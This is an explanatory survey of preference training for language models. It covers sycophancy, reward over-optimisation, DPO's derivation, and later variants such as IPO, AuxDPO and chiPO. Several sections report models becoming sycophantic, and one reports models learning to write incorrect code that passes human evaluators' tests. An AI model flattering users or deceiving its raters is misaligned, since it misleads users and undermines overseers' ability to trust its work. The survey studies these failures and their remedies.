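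Before the release, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than the testers' concerns and released the model. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. The user trial relied partly on the same thumbs ratings as the training, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to win users' approval too well. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since promised to treat sycophantic behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when user tests look good.

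### How much comes from preference training?

The theory explains how comparisons can increase sycophancy but not how much of a typical model's sycophancy they cause. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three small open models: SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. They tested whether the models gave up correct answers under pressure, agreed with users' opinions, and flattered people who asked for advice.

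After supervised fine-tuning alone, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 percentage points on average. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose much more, by 11.7 points, in a later stage that used automatically checkable rewards.

This is good evidence that preference comparisons aren't the only cause of sycophancy, but they may still contribute to it. Much of the fine-tuning data came from larger models that had already been through preference training, and their example answers could have passed the sycophancy on. The preference stage in all three models also used DPO or a similar method, so the results don't show what PPO on a learned reward would have done. In all three preference datasets, the chosen responses activated the models'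 internal representation of sycophancy more strongly than the rejected ones.

Users are often right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) recorded in *From Preference Data to Personalization* whether each user's claim deserved agreement. In Anthropic's data, the chosen response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on models' answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset built to capture diverse values from raters in five countries.

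The differences were greater for moral or interpersonal claims that the researchers' grading model classified as invalid. For these claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Whether human feedback favours flattery therefore depends on who compares the answers and what the developers ask them to consider.

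Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 models on 3,298 messages designed to elicit agreement. Placing a profile of the user just before the message increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. Developers can thus make a finished model more sycophantic without further training by adding information about the user to its prompt.

### Answers that persuade without being right

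Training can teach a policy to produce errors that raters can't see, which is worse than flattery because a user who enjoys flattery may still recognise it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) checks people's judgements of answers against known correct labels, before and after RLHF. The study looks for misleading answers under ordinary training, whereas earlier work had used rewards designed to be easy to exploit.

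On a programming task, the models learned to write partly incorrect programs that passed every test the human evaluators had designed. The programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors people look for. A rater could therefore make a sensible check and still approve an incorrect program. As with the robot hand, more labels from people who check in the same way would only reinforce the mistake. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't show how often current models mislead people, but more capable models could presumably write errors that are harder to find.

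### What the remedies fix

The KL penalty is the oldest remedy, but in Gao's experiments it had about the same effect as stopping training early. At any given distance from the initial policy, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. Stopping early is still worthwhile, but finding the point where quality peaks requires a measure other than the learned reward, which keeps rising past that point.

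Collecting fresh labels during training helps more. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, and training a new reward model for each, raises the final score by b × d × log k. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.5, a single round of reinforcement learning peaks at a score of 1.36, when d is 2.72. Two rounds covering the same distance would reach 2.30. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round, which the team didn't test. New comparisons correct a reward model's mistakes about what raters choose, but if the raters favour long or flattering answers, each round of labels repeats that bias.

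Ensembles of reward models address the same kind of mistake. If separately trained models disagree about a response, a high score for it is suspect, and developers can lower it. Rafailov and colleagues cite two 2023 papers on the idea, and the title of one includes the claim that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Ensembles can't be expected to remove a bias in the comparisons, because every model learns it and so the models don't disagree.

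Developers can also correct for a known bias directly. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO, length-adjusted win rates rose. Quality still rose and then fell during training, though, and the decline may have been worse than without the penalty. Under a tight KL constraint, the model trained with the penalty did worse than the one trained without it. Correcting for length evidently left other errors that the model could exploit.

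Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the reward that stops training from increasing agreement with false claims. In the example above, this change subtracts 0.49 from the score of every agreeing answer, which keeps the rate of agreement at 30%. They haven't trained a model this way, but they cite an earlier experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. The method needs a detector that recognises false claims and answers that endorse them, even subtly. Such a detector would make mistakes, and a policy trained against it could learn to exploit them.

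## Direct Preference Optimization and its derivation, 2023

The reinforcement learning stage was the most troublesome part of RLHF as OpenAI and Anthropic practised it in 2022. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a policy can learn from the same comparisons without that stage.

For any reward function, a formula gives the policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty. Solving this formula for the reward gives a reward function for which a given policy is optimal. DPO adjusts the policy until the corresponding reward function fits the raters' choices.

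### The best policy for a known reward

Take one prompt x, and suppose for now that someone knows the reward r(x,y) of every possible response y. RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty:

$$\sum_y \pi(y|x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

Suppose the prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and β is 1. A policy that keeps the reference probabilities has no penalty and scores 0.70. A policy that always answers C gets a reward of 2 but has a penalty of log(1/0.2), or 1.61, so it scores 0.39.

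The best policy lies in between. To find it, multiply each reference probability by exp(r/β), then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

| Response | Reference probability | Reward r | exp(r) | Product | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
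| A | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 7.39 | 1.48 | 0.53 |

The products add up to 2.79, which is the normalising term Z. This policy scores 1.03.

To see why no other policy can do better, take the logarithm of the formula and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Now replace r in the quantity being maximised with this expression. The reference probabilities cancel, leaving

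$$\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The score is therefore highest when π = π*, where it equals β log Z, or log 2.79 = 1.03. The reference model's KL divergence from π* is 0.33, so its score is lower, at 0.70.

This formula predates 2023. Ziegler and colleagues used it in 2019 to estimate the highest reward possible at each distance from the reference model, and the formula for sycophancy in the previous section applies it to just two kinds of answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpreted it as a rule for updating beliefs. In their interpretation, the reference model is the starting belief about which text to produce, exp(r/β) is the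 evidence, and the best policy is the updated belief.

Z is a sum over every possible response. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are about 10¹¹³ possible continuations of 24 tokens. That is too many terms to add up, and even a rough estimate of Z takes a lot of computation.

### From the policy back to the reward

Suppose we know the best policy from the example but not the rewards. The logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability to its reference probability is −1.03 for A, −0.03 for B and 0.97 for C. Each value is 1.03 lower than the original reward because the term β log Z is missing. But the difference between C and A is 0.97 + 1.03 = 2, the same as the difference between their rewards.

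The Bradley–Terry formula needs only that gap. When a rater compares two responses to the same prompt, both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2|x)}\right)$$

In the example, C beats A with probability σ(2), or 88%, and calculating this doesn't require Z. The formula now gives the probability of each choice using only two language models.

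### The loss

Nobody knows the raters' reward in practice, so nobody knows π* either. DPO puts the policy in training, π_θ, in its place and fits the parameters θ by maximum likelihood. This means minimising the average over the preference dataset of

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

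where y_w and y_l are again the chosen and rejected responses. It is the loss used to train a reward model, with each score replaced by β times a log ratio. Rafailov and colleagues call this replacement the implicit reward, and subtitled their paper "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

Training usually starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so both log ratios are 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69, for every comparison. Suppose raters choose C over A 88% of the time. The average loss falls to its minimum of 0.37 when the policy's implicit rewards for C and A differ by 2. If the gap grows to 4, the loss rises to 0.49 because the larger gap overstates how often raters choose C. Given enough comparisons among all three responses, the policy with the lowest loss is the best policy in the table.

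For each comparison, DPO needs only the probabilities of the two responses under the policy and under the frozen reference model. The policy doesn't have to generate responses during training. DPO also doesn't calculate a separate KL penalty, because the loss already includes β and the reference model.

### What one training step does

The gradient of the loss shows how a small change in the parameters would affect it, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. Writing r̂ for a response's implicit reward and g for the gradient of its log probability under the policy, with the subscripts w and l for the chosen and rejected responses, the gradient of the loss for one comparison is

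$$-\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)\,\big[g_w - g_l\big]$$

The term in square brackets raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(…) in front is a weight between 0 and 1 that scales the update. The weight is 0.5 at the start. It is 0.12 if the policy ranks the chosen response higher by 2, and 0.88 if it ranks the rejected response higher by 2.

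The weights also explain why training settles where it does. When C leads A by 2, the 88% of comparisons that favour C each push with a weight of 0.12, and the 12% that favour A each push the other way with a weight of 0.88, so the two effects cancel exactly.

Rafailov and colleagues tried unlikelihood training, a simpler method that raises the probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones without this weight. It worked on a simple task, but its summaries of Reddit posts included "girl" followed by more than a hundred repetitions of "when". The reference model enters the gradient only through the weight, so without the weight nothing keeps the policy near the reference model. The simpler objective can also be improved without limit by making a rejected response ever less likely, regardless of the effect on the rest of the text.

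### Rewards that differ only by prompt

Under the Bradley–Terry model, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the predicted preferences. Rafailov and colleagues call reward functions that differ only in this way equivalent, and prove that they have the same best policy. Adding the amount multiplies Z and every product of reference probability and exponentiated reward by the same factor, which cancels. The ambiguity in the reward is therefore harmless for training.

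Theorem 1 in their paper shows that allowing only rewards of the form β log(π/π_ref) isn't restrictive. As long as β is positive and the reference model gives every response nonzero probability, each group of equivalent rewards contains a reward of this form, and a further proof shows that it contains only one. In the example, that reward is −1.03 for A, −0.03 for B and 0.97 for C. It is the only version for which Z equals 1, so the reference probabilities multiplied by exp(r/β) already form a probability distribution.

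The theorem describes which rewards a policy can represent if the policy can take any form. It doesn't guarantee that training a particular network on a limited dataset will find the right policy, or that the raters' choices came from a reward.

### Positive film reviews

The first experiment tested whether DPO optimises what RLHF is supposed to optimise. The task was to continue film reviews positively, starting from their first two to eight tokens. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on reviews, had it write four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and paired these in all six possible ways. A ready-made sentiment classifier labelled the more positive continuation in each pair as preferred. As in Christiano and colleagues' tests with synthetic labels, the true reward was known, so the researchers could measure each policy's reward exactly.

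Rafailov and colleagues trained 22 policies using several methods, varying how strongly each policy was kept close to the reference model. Every 100 steps, they recorded the policy's average reward and its KL divergence from the reference model. DPO earned the highest reward at every KL divergence, beating all the other methods, including a version of PPO trained on the sentiment classifier's true scores instead of a learned reward.

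Since both methods have the same optimal policy, that last result shows that PPO did not reach it. PPO had also fallen short of the estimated best result in 2019. Rafailov and colleagues tuned their own version of PPO, but other settings might have done better. The classifier always ranked the more positive text higher, whereas the Bradley–Terry model assumes that choices are partly random. DPO evidently worked despite this difference, at least on a simple task.

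### Summaries, with GPT-4 as judge

The summarization experiment used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and the comparisons of Reddit post summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 judged each model-written summary against one written by a person. DPO won 61% of the time and PPO 57%, each at its best sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At high temperatures, PPO's summaries became no better than the base GPT-J model's, while the quality of DPO's declined much less.

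The researchers also trained a model to imitate only the chosen summaries, which hardly improved on ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Earlier experiments had not settled whether preference training worked because of the comparisons or just because it used more data. Here, the chosen summaries were much more useful when the model was trained to contrast them with the ones raters had rejected.

To check GPT-4's judgement, the team recruited 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students in computer science and related subjects. The volunteers preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of 272 judgements. The margin of error is at least six points, so the result is fairly weak evidence that DPO was better, but good evidence that it wasn't much worse.

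GPT-4's choice between DPO and PPO summaries depended on the wording of the prompt. When the researchers asked only which summary better covered the important points, GPT-4 chose DPO's 47% of the time, so PPO would have won. When they also asked it to penalise unimportant detail, it chose DPO's 54% of the time, closer to the volunteers' 58%. The researchers used the second prompt for their main results because, with the first, GPT-4 favoured longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. With the second prompt, GPT-4 agreed with individual volunteers 67% of the time on these pairs, while volunteers agreed with each other 65% of the time.

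The team then tested both policies on summarizing news articles, without further training. DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 36% of the time, and PPO's did 26% of the time. This suggests that DPO's advantage wasn't limited to Reddit posts. There was reason to doubt this beforehand, because PPO, unlike DPO, can also train on prompts for which nobody has compared responses.

### Conversations, with a weak opponent

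For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues used Anthropic's helpful and harmless comparisons and the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They had no supervised model to use as the reference, so they made one by fine-tuning Pythia on the chosen responses. In evaluations by GPT-4, DPO was the only computationally efficient method tested whose answers beat the chosen responses in the dataset. It matched or outperformed using a reward model to pick the best of 128 responses.

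For the comparison with PPO, the team tried a publicly available model trained by PPO on the same data, but couldn't find a prompt or temperature at which it beat the untuned Pythia. They instead used the best-of-128 method as a rough stand-in for PPO. The substitute is sensible, but the experiment can't show that DPO beats a well-trained PPO assistant.

The published examples also give reason to doubt GPT-4 as a judge. In one, a user asks "what is 7 plus 2", and the chosen response in the dataset is "11". The DPO model correctly answers 9, then rambles about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". GPT-4 prefers "11" and calls it accurate.

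The models in these experiments had at most 6 billion parameters, and the researchers left open whether DPO would work on much larger ones. They also suspected that a slight decline late in the dialogue training was due to over-optimisation, which the 2024 experiments in the previous section found in DPO more generally.

### What DPO takes from the data

DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons. A reward model usually does too, within one round of training, but PPO then uses it to score new responses that the policy generates. DPO's loss includes only the responses in the dataset, so it affects the probability of other text only indirectly.

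DPO also keeps the Bradley–Terry model. If a rater's preferences are circular, as they could be under the 2017 Hopper instructions, DPO is no better than a reward model at finding a reward that explains them.

In the standard procedure, raters compare responses from the reference model. The derivation doesn't require this, but using these responses means that the comparisons cover the kind of text the policy is likely to write at the start of training. In practice, researchers often reuse public datasets instead. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) criticises the original experiments for relying on human comparisons of other models' responses without studying how much this matters. The criticism applies to the summarisation and dialogue experiments, but not to the film-review experiment, where the reference model wrote the responses. Later work examined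 this issue and other reasons why DPO and two-stage RLHF can produce different policies.

DPO changes the optimiser but keeps the same evidence about what people want. Lambert writes in his book that it solves the same problem with "literally the same data", so the raters, prompts and recorded choices can stay the same.

Direct Preference Optimization is called "direct" because it trains the policy without a separate reward model. The policy can still reflect people's wishes only as far as their choices reveal them.

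In the sycophancy example from the previous section, with β at 0.25, the policy with the lowest DPO loss agrees with the false claim exactly as often as the best policy under a learned reward. DPO would also have learned to copy if the raters had chosen copied sentences to save time.

Korbak and colleagues had already distinguished between two ways this kind of training can fail. Developers may choose the wrong target distribution of text, or the model may not reach the right one. DPO is a simpler way to reach the target distribution, but the raters' choices still determine what that distribution is.

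### Uptake in open models

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes several other methods from about the same time as DPO that also tried to avoid reinforcement learning. One, SLiC-HF, pushes the log probability of the chosen response above that of the rejected one by a fixed margin, and adds a term for imitating a good response. Lambert considers SLiC-HF the first modern method of this kind, but it wasn't widely adopted, for reasons he finds hard to separate.

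DPO took a few months to spread because, according to Lambert, people first had to find suitable data and discover that DPO needs a surprisingly low learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters. Its wider use began with Zephyr, a model from Hugging Face. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral on conversations written by GPT-3.5, then applied DPO with a learning rate 40 times lower than in fine-tuning. Training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 graphics processors.

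Zephyr's preference data came from GPT-4 rather than human raters. It was drawn from the UltraFeedback dataset, in which GPT-4 scores four models' responses to each of 64,000 prompts. Tunstall and colleagues used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and picked one of the other three at random as the rejected one. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation that GPT-4 marks out of 10, Zephyr scored 7.34, against 6.86 for Meta's Llama 2 chat model, which was ten times larger and was trained on a great deal of human feedback. However, GPT-4 also supplied the training scores, and they warn that it is biased towards long answers and models trained on its own output.

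Their smaller tests are more informative because the same judge scored every version. Supervised fine-tuning alone scored 6.64. Further fine-tuning on the best UltraFeedback responses lowered the score to 6.19, while using DPO instead raised it to 7.00. DPO without supervised fine-tuning scored only 4.76, and the model struggled even with the format of a conversation.

In November 2023, *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues) applied Zephyr's recipe to Tülu 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters, more than ten times the size of those in the original DPO experiments. Training remained stable, and the largest model's win rate on AlpacaEval, which also uses GPT-4 as judge, rose from 86.6% to 95.1%. But its score on multilingual question answering fell from 53.6 to 35.8, and its average over all the tests fell slightly. The following month, Mistral's Mixtral had the best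 MT-Bench score of any model with downloadable weights. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) describes the model as trained by supervised fine-tuning and then DPO.

Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes using DPO on a much larger model, with 405 billion parameters. Meta also tried PPO and found that DPO needed less computation and performed better, especially at following instructions, though the report gives no figures for this comparison. In each of six training rounds, raters compared responses from the latest models. Meta mainly used the newest comparisons for DPO so that the training data resembled the policy's current outputs. It also modified the loss, for example by adding a term that keeps the chosen responses likely.

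Meta trained Llama 3 with DPO instead of reinforcement learning, but still used a reward model and regularly collected new human preference data. For each prompt, the previous round's model generated between 10 and 30 responses, the reward model selected the best one, and Meta trained the next model to imitate it before starting DPO.

More recent open models use DPO for a different purpose. *Olmo 3* (2025) presents it mainly as a way to improve reasoning beyond what imitation can achieve, rather than to match human preferences. Many of its pairs label a response from a 32-billion-parameter model as chosen and one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model as rejected. Nobody compared the two responses. The label records only which model wrote each one, and DPO trains on whatever distinguishes them. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026)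 counts 125,000 such pairs in the model's DPO data, along with 125,000 that a GPT model judged. In that study, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model agreed with users' mistaken or biased claims more than twice as often after DPO as before.

*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes using the same kind of pairs on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. At first, DPO made the model less accurate than it had been after supervised fine-tuning. The mechanisms that spread work evenly among the parts had been set up for much higher learning rates, and the developers fixed the problem by switching them off.

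Other developers have gone back to reinforcement learning. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses a publicly available reward model for open-ended questions instead of DPO. Its developers wanted to reward responses the policy writes during training, which a fixed preference dataset doesn't include.

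## Where Direct Preference Optimization departs from the two-stage method, 2023 to 2026

DPO and two-stage RLHF have the same optimal policy under certain conditions, but real training often violates those conditions. Developers therefore can't choose between the two methods on cost alone.

### When the two methods agree

Given the same reference model, the same β and unlimited comparisons, Direct Preference Optimization and the two-stage method produce the same policy if four conditions hold. The comparisons must cover every response the reference model could give, and no response or group of responses can beat the rest every time. The policy must be able to assign any set of probabilities to the responses, and both training runs must reach their best possible result.

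*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that the two methods agree even when raters don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, because both fit the same formula to the same choices. Circular preferences, as in the Hopper example, therefore make both methods fail in the same way.

### Comparisons that always go one way

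When response A always beats response B, the gap between their scores grows without limit, as in any Bradley–Terry fit. DPO's ideal policy then never produces B, whatever the value of β. For DPO to predict that A wins 99% of the time, the implicit rewards must differ by 4.6. The log ratio of the two responses' probabilities then has to move by 4.6 if β is 1, or by 46 if β is 0.1, so a larger β only slows this movement.

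Real preferences are rarely certain, but small samples often make them look that way. If raters choose A over B 80% of the time, three comparisons will all favour A about half the time. Most preference datasets record only one choice for each pair, so every preference in them looks certain.

Two-stage RLHF has the same weakness in principle, since the ideal reward gap is infinite too. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that the weakness matters less in practice because reward models underfit. If a reward model learns a gap of 3, the best policy with β at 1 raises the ratio of A's probability to B's to only about 20 times its value under the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model to limit the policy in this way, though developers can get some of the same effect by stopping training early. The argument is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it on language models.

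Its authors' alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), changes what counts as success. On the Bradley–Terry scale, raising a response's chance of winning from 50% to 73% is worth one point, and so is raising it from 99% to 99.6%. IPO uses the plain probability of winning instead. Its ideal policy maximises the chance of beating a response drawn from the source of the compared responses, minus the KL penalty. For each comparison, training minimises

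$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

IPO's loss has a finite target, 1/(2β), and rises if the policy overshoots it. Suppose the reference model gives responses A and B equal probability, and A is always preferred. IPO's best policy produces A 51% of the time with β at 10, 62% with β at 1 and 99% with β at 0.1. DPO's best policy produces A every time at all three values of β.

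In a small experiment with three options and one comparison of each pair, DPO converged on the option that had won both its comparisons, at every value of β tested. IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was large.

IPO also produces a different policy from DPO and RLHF when preferences are uncertain and data is plentiful. If response A beats response B 73% of the time and β is 1, DPO and RLHF both raise A's probability from 50% to 73%, while IPO raises it only to 56%. IPO has a different target policy, so it isn't a more reliable way to recover the usual RLHF policy.

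*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO's regularization is also incomplete. The loss limits how far the ratio between two responses' probabilities can move, but not how far each probability can. Both could fall from 40% to 4% without changing the loss.

Later tests don't favour IPO. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten preference-training methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. IPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 21.5%, compared with 24.6% for DPO.

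### A policy that can't represent every reward

DPO's derivation assumes that the policy can assign any probability to any response. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so changing one probability also changes others. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show how this mismatch can make DPO go wrong even with unlimited, accurate comparisons.

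In their example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one adjustable number θ and gives the responses probabilities in the proportions

$$e^{\theta} : e^{-\theta} : 1$$

At θ = 0 each response has a probability of one third, and the average reward is 2. Raising θ makes the first response more likely and the second, which is the best, less likely, so the policy can't raise the probability of both.

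Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses. The first is better by 1, so raters choose it 73% of the time. DPO matches this figure by setting βθ to 1, so if β is 1, θ is also 1 and the policy favours the second-best response. The few comparisons that involve the best response have almost no influence.

Two-stage RLHF uses the same data differently. Its reward model can learn all three rewards separately, because with unlimited data even rare comparisons are plentiful. Policy optimization then finds the θ that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty, which is about −1.

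| Training, with β = 1 | First response (reward 2) | Second response (reward 3) | Third response (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, mostly first against third | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| DPO, mostly first against second | 19% | 51% | 31% | 2.20 |
| RLHF with accurate rewards | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |

DPO can therefore make this policy better or worse depending on which pairs the developers collected. RLHF with accurate rewards can't lower the average reward, because the policy can always stay at the reference model, which incurs no penalty. However, the reward model must be flexible enough to learn those rewards, and one as limited as this policy would have the same problem as DPO.

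Gopalan and colleagues also discuss an earlier example by Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in which DPO doesn't move from the reference policy. That example relied on an unusually symmetrical reward. Gopalan and colleagues' own example is more damaging because training makes the policy worse, but it shows only that the failure is possible. Nobody has measured how often a language model's billions of parameters conflict in this way.

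The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, gives each response in the dataset an adjustable number, which the loss adds to the response's implicit reward. Unrestricted, these numbers could fit the raters' choices by themselves, and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore penalises any set of numbers that would change which policy RLHF selects, as judged by small changes to the reference model.

In the three-response example, the first two responses must therefore have the same extra number. These numbers can account for how the third response compares with the others, but the difference between the first two has to come from θ. With β at 1, θ becomes −0.5, whichever pair raters compared most often. The average reward rises to 2.20, short of RLHF's 2.42. The two methods give closer results as β grows and the policy stays nearer the reference model.

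The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on UltraFeedback comparisons and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Before this training, the model answered 25.4% correctly. The DPO version answered 27.1% correctly, the IPO version 31.7% and the AuxDPO version 39.3%. When the training pairs came from MMLU-Pro, AuxDPO's lead over DPO was smaller, 52.0% to 46.6%. These are large gains, but the tables don't include two-stage RLHF, so they don't show whether AuxDPO reaches the policy it is meant to reach. Multiple-choice accuracy is also an odd measure of how well a model follows raters' preferences.

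### Text that nobody compared

Missing comparisons cause a separate problem, even for a fully flexible policy. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO can move probability to responses that no rater has judged. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) give an example in which DPO can do this but PPO can't. The reference model gives two responses with equal probability and never gives a third, and the only comparison favors the first response over the second. A policy that gives the first response 10% of the time, the third 90% and never the second has the lowest possible DPO loss. PPO can't produce this policy, because giving a response that the reference model never gives would incur an infinite KL penalty.

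Xu and colleagues conclude from this example that DPO can reach every policy PPO can reach, and some that PPO cannot. But the second half of the proof needs a reference probability of exactly zero, and a language model normally gives every response a nonzero probability. If the third response had a reference probability of 1%, the dataset would still contain no information about its reward, so a reward model could overrate it and PPO would then favour it too.

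The more practical difference is that PPO applies a KL penalty to every response it generates during training, including those no rater has seen. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) adds that DPO's implicit reward is poorly calibrated where the reference model assigns low probability. Much of the text that raters have not seen falls in this range.

Xu's team tested the idea on an artificial problem with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one response missing from the comparisons from 11% to 23%. The learned reward model also overrated some missing responses, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low. On a real dataset about safe and helpful answers, DPO improved when the team reduced the mismatch between the compared responses and the model's own output. This supports Meta's practice with Llama 3 of collecting new comparisons from the latest models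 in every round.

### When the chosen response becomes less likely

The DPO loss falls whenever the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's grows, even if both become less likely, although people often describe DPO as making chosen responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. Suppose both responses start at a probability of 10%, and training lowers the chosen one to 5% and the rejected one to 0.5%. With β at 1, the loss for this comparison drops from 0.69 to 0.10, yet training has moved 14.5 percentage points of probability to responses outside the comparison.

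According to Gopalan and colleagues, *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) showed that a single step of DPO training can lower the probability of the preferred response, an effect researchers call likelihood displacement.

A fall in the probability of a preferred response isn't always a fault. In the example used to derive DPO, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C, raters choose B over A 73% of the time, but the best policy lowers B's probability from 30% to 29% because C is better than both. RLHF would do the same. The fall is harmful when the probability moves to a worse response, and the DPO loss doesn't distinguish the two cases if no rater has compared the responses that gained probability.

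*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) constructs an example in which DPO does harm. The policy can represent only certain reward functions, and some responses are missing from the dataset. DPO wrongly infers high rewards for the missing responses and lowers the probability of responses that raters preferred. A large β prevents this but also stops the policy from learning much. Another common remedy, similar to one Meta used for Llama 3, adds a term that rewards imitation of good responses, but it also fails in this example.

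The paper's method, χPO, replaces the KL divergence with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes large increases in probability far more heavily. If a response's probability rises from 1% to 98%, the KL divergence is about 4.4, whereas the chi-squared divergence is about 95. A small β can therefore prevent such a jump while still letting the policy learn from ordinary comparisons. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the method as provably robust to overoptimisation, unlike standard DPO, though the proof covers only errors in fitting the raters' choices.

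### A reference model that favours the wrong response

Yang and colleagues argue that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the best RLHF policy makes the chosen response more likely than the rejected one in every pair. Otherwise, they write, the methods optimise "fundamentally different objectives". A worked case shows that this claim is false when the policy is fully flexible and the data unlimited.

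Let the log gap be the logarithm of the chosen response's probability minus that of the rejected response. Suppose it is −3 under the reference model, which makes the rejected response 20 times likelier. If the chosen response's true reward is higher by 1 and β is 0.5, the log gap under the best RLHF policy is

$$-3 + \frac{1}{0.5} = -1$$

After training, the rejected response is still 2.7 times as likely as the chosen one. If these are the only two responses, training raises the chosen response's probability from 5% to 27%, although raters prefer it 73% of the time.

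DPO's loss is lowest when its implicit reward gap equals the true gap of 1. This requires the log gap to rise by 1/0.5 = 2, from −3 to −1, the same change as in RLHF.

According to the proof that the methods diverge, a policy that favours the chosen response slightly more than the best RLHF policy does has a lower DPO loss. But the proof includes only the comparisons that response won. In the worked case, moving the log gap from −1 to 0 lowers the loss on those comparisons from 0.31 to 0.20, but raises it on the remaining 27% from 1.31 to 1.70. The average loss rises from 0.58 to 0.60. An appendix to the same paper gives a formula for DPO's best policy, which yields a log gap of −1 in this case.

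If the dataset contained only wins for one response, DPO would increase the gap without limit. The ideal reward gap would also be infinite, so this is the same problem of one-sided comparisons.

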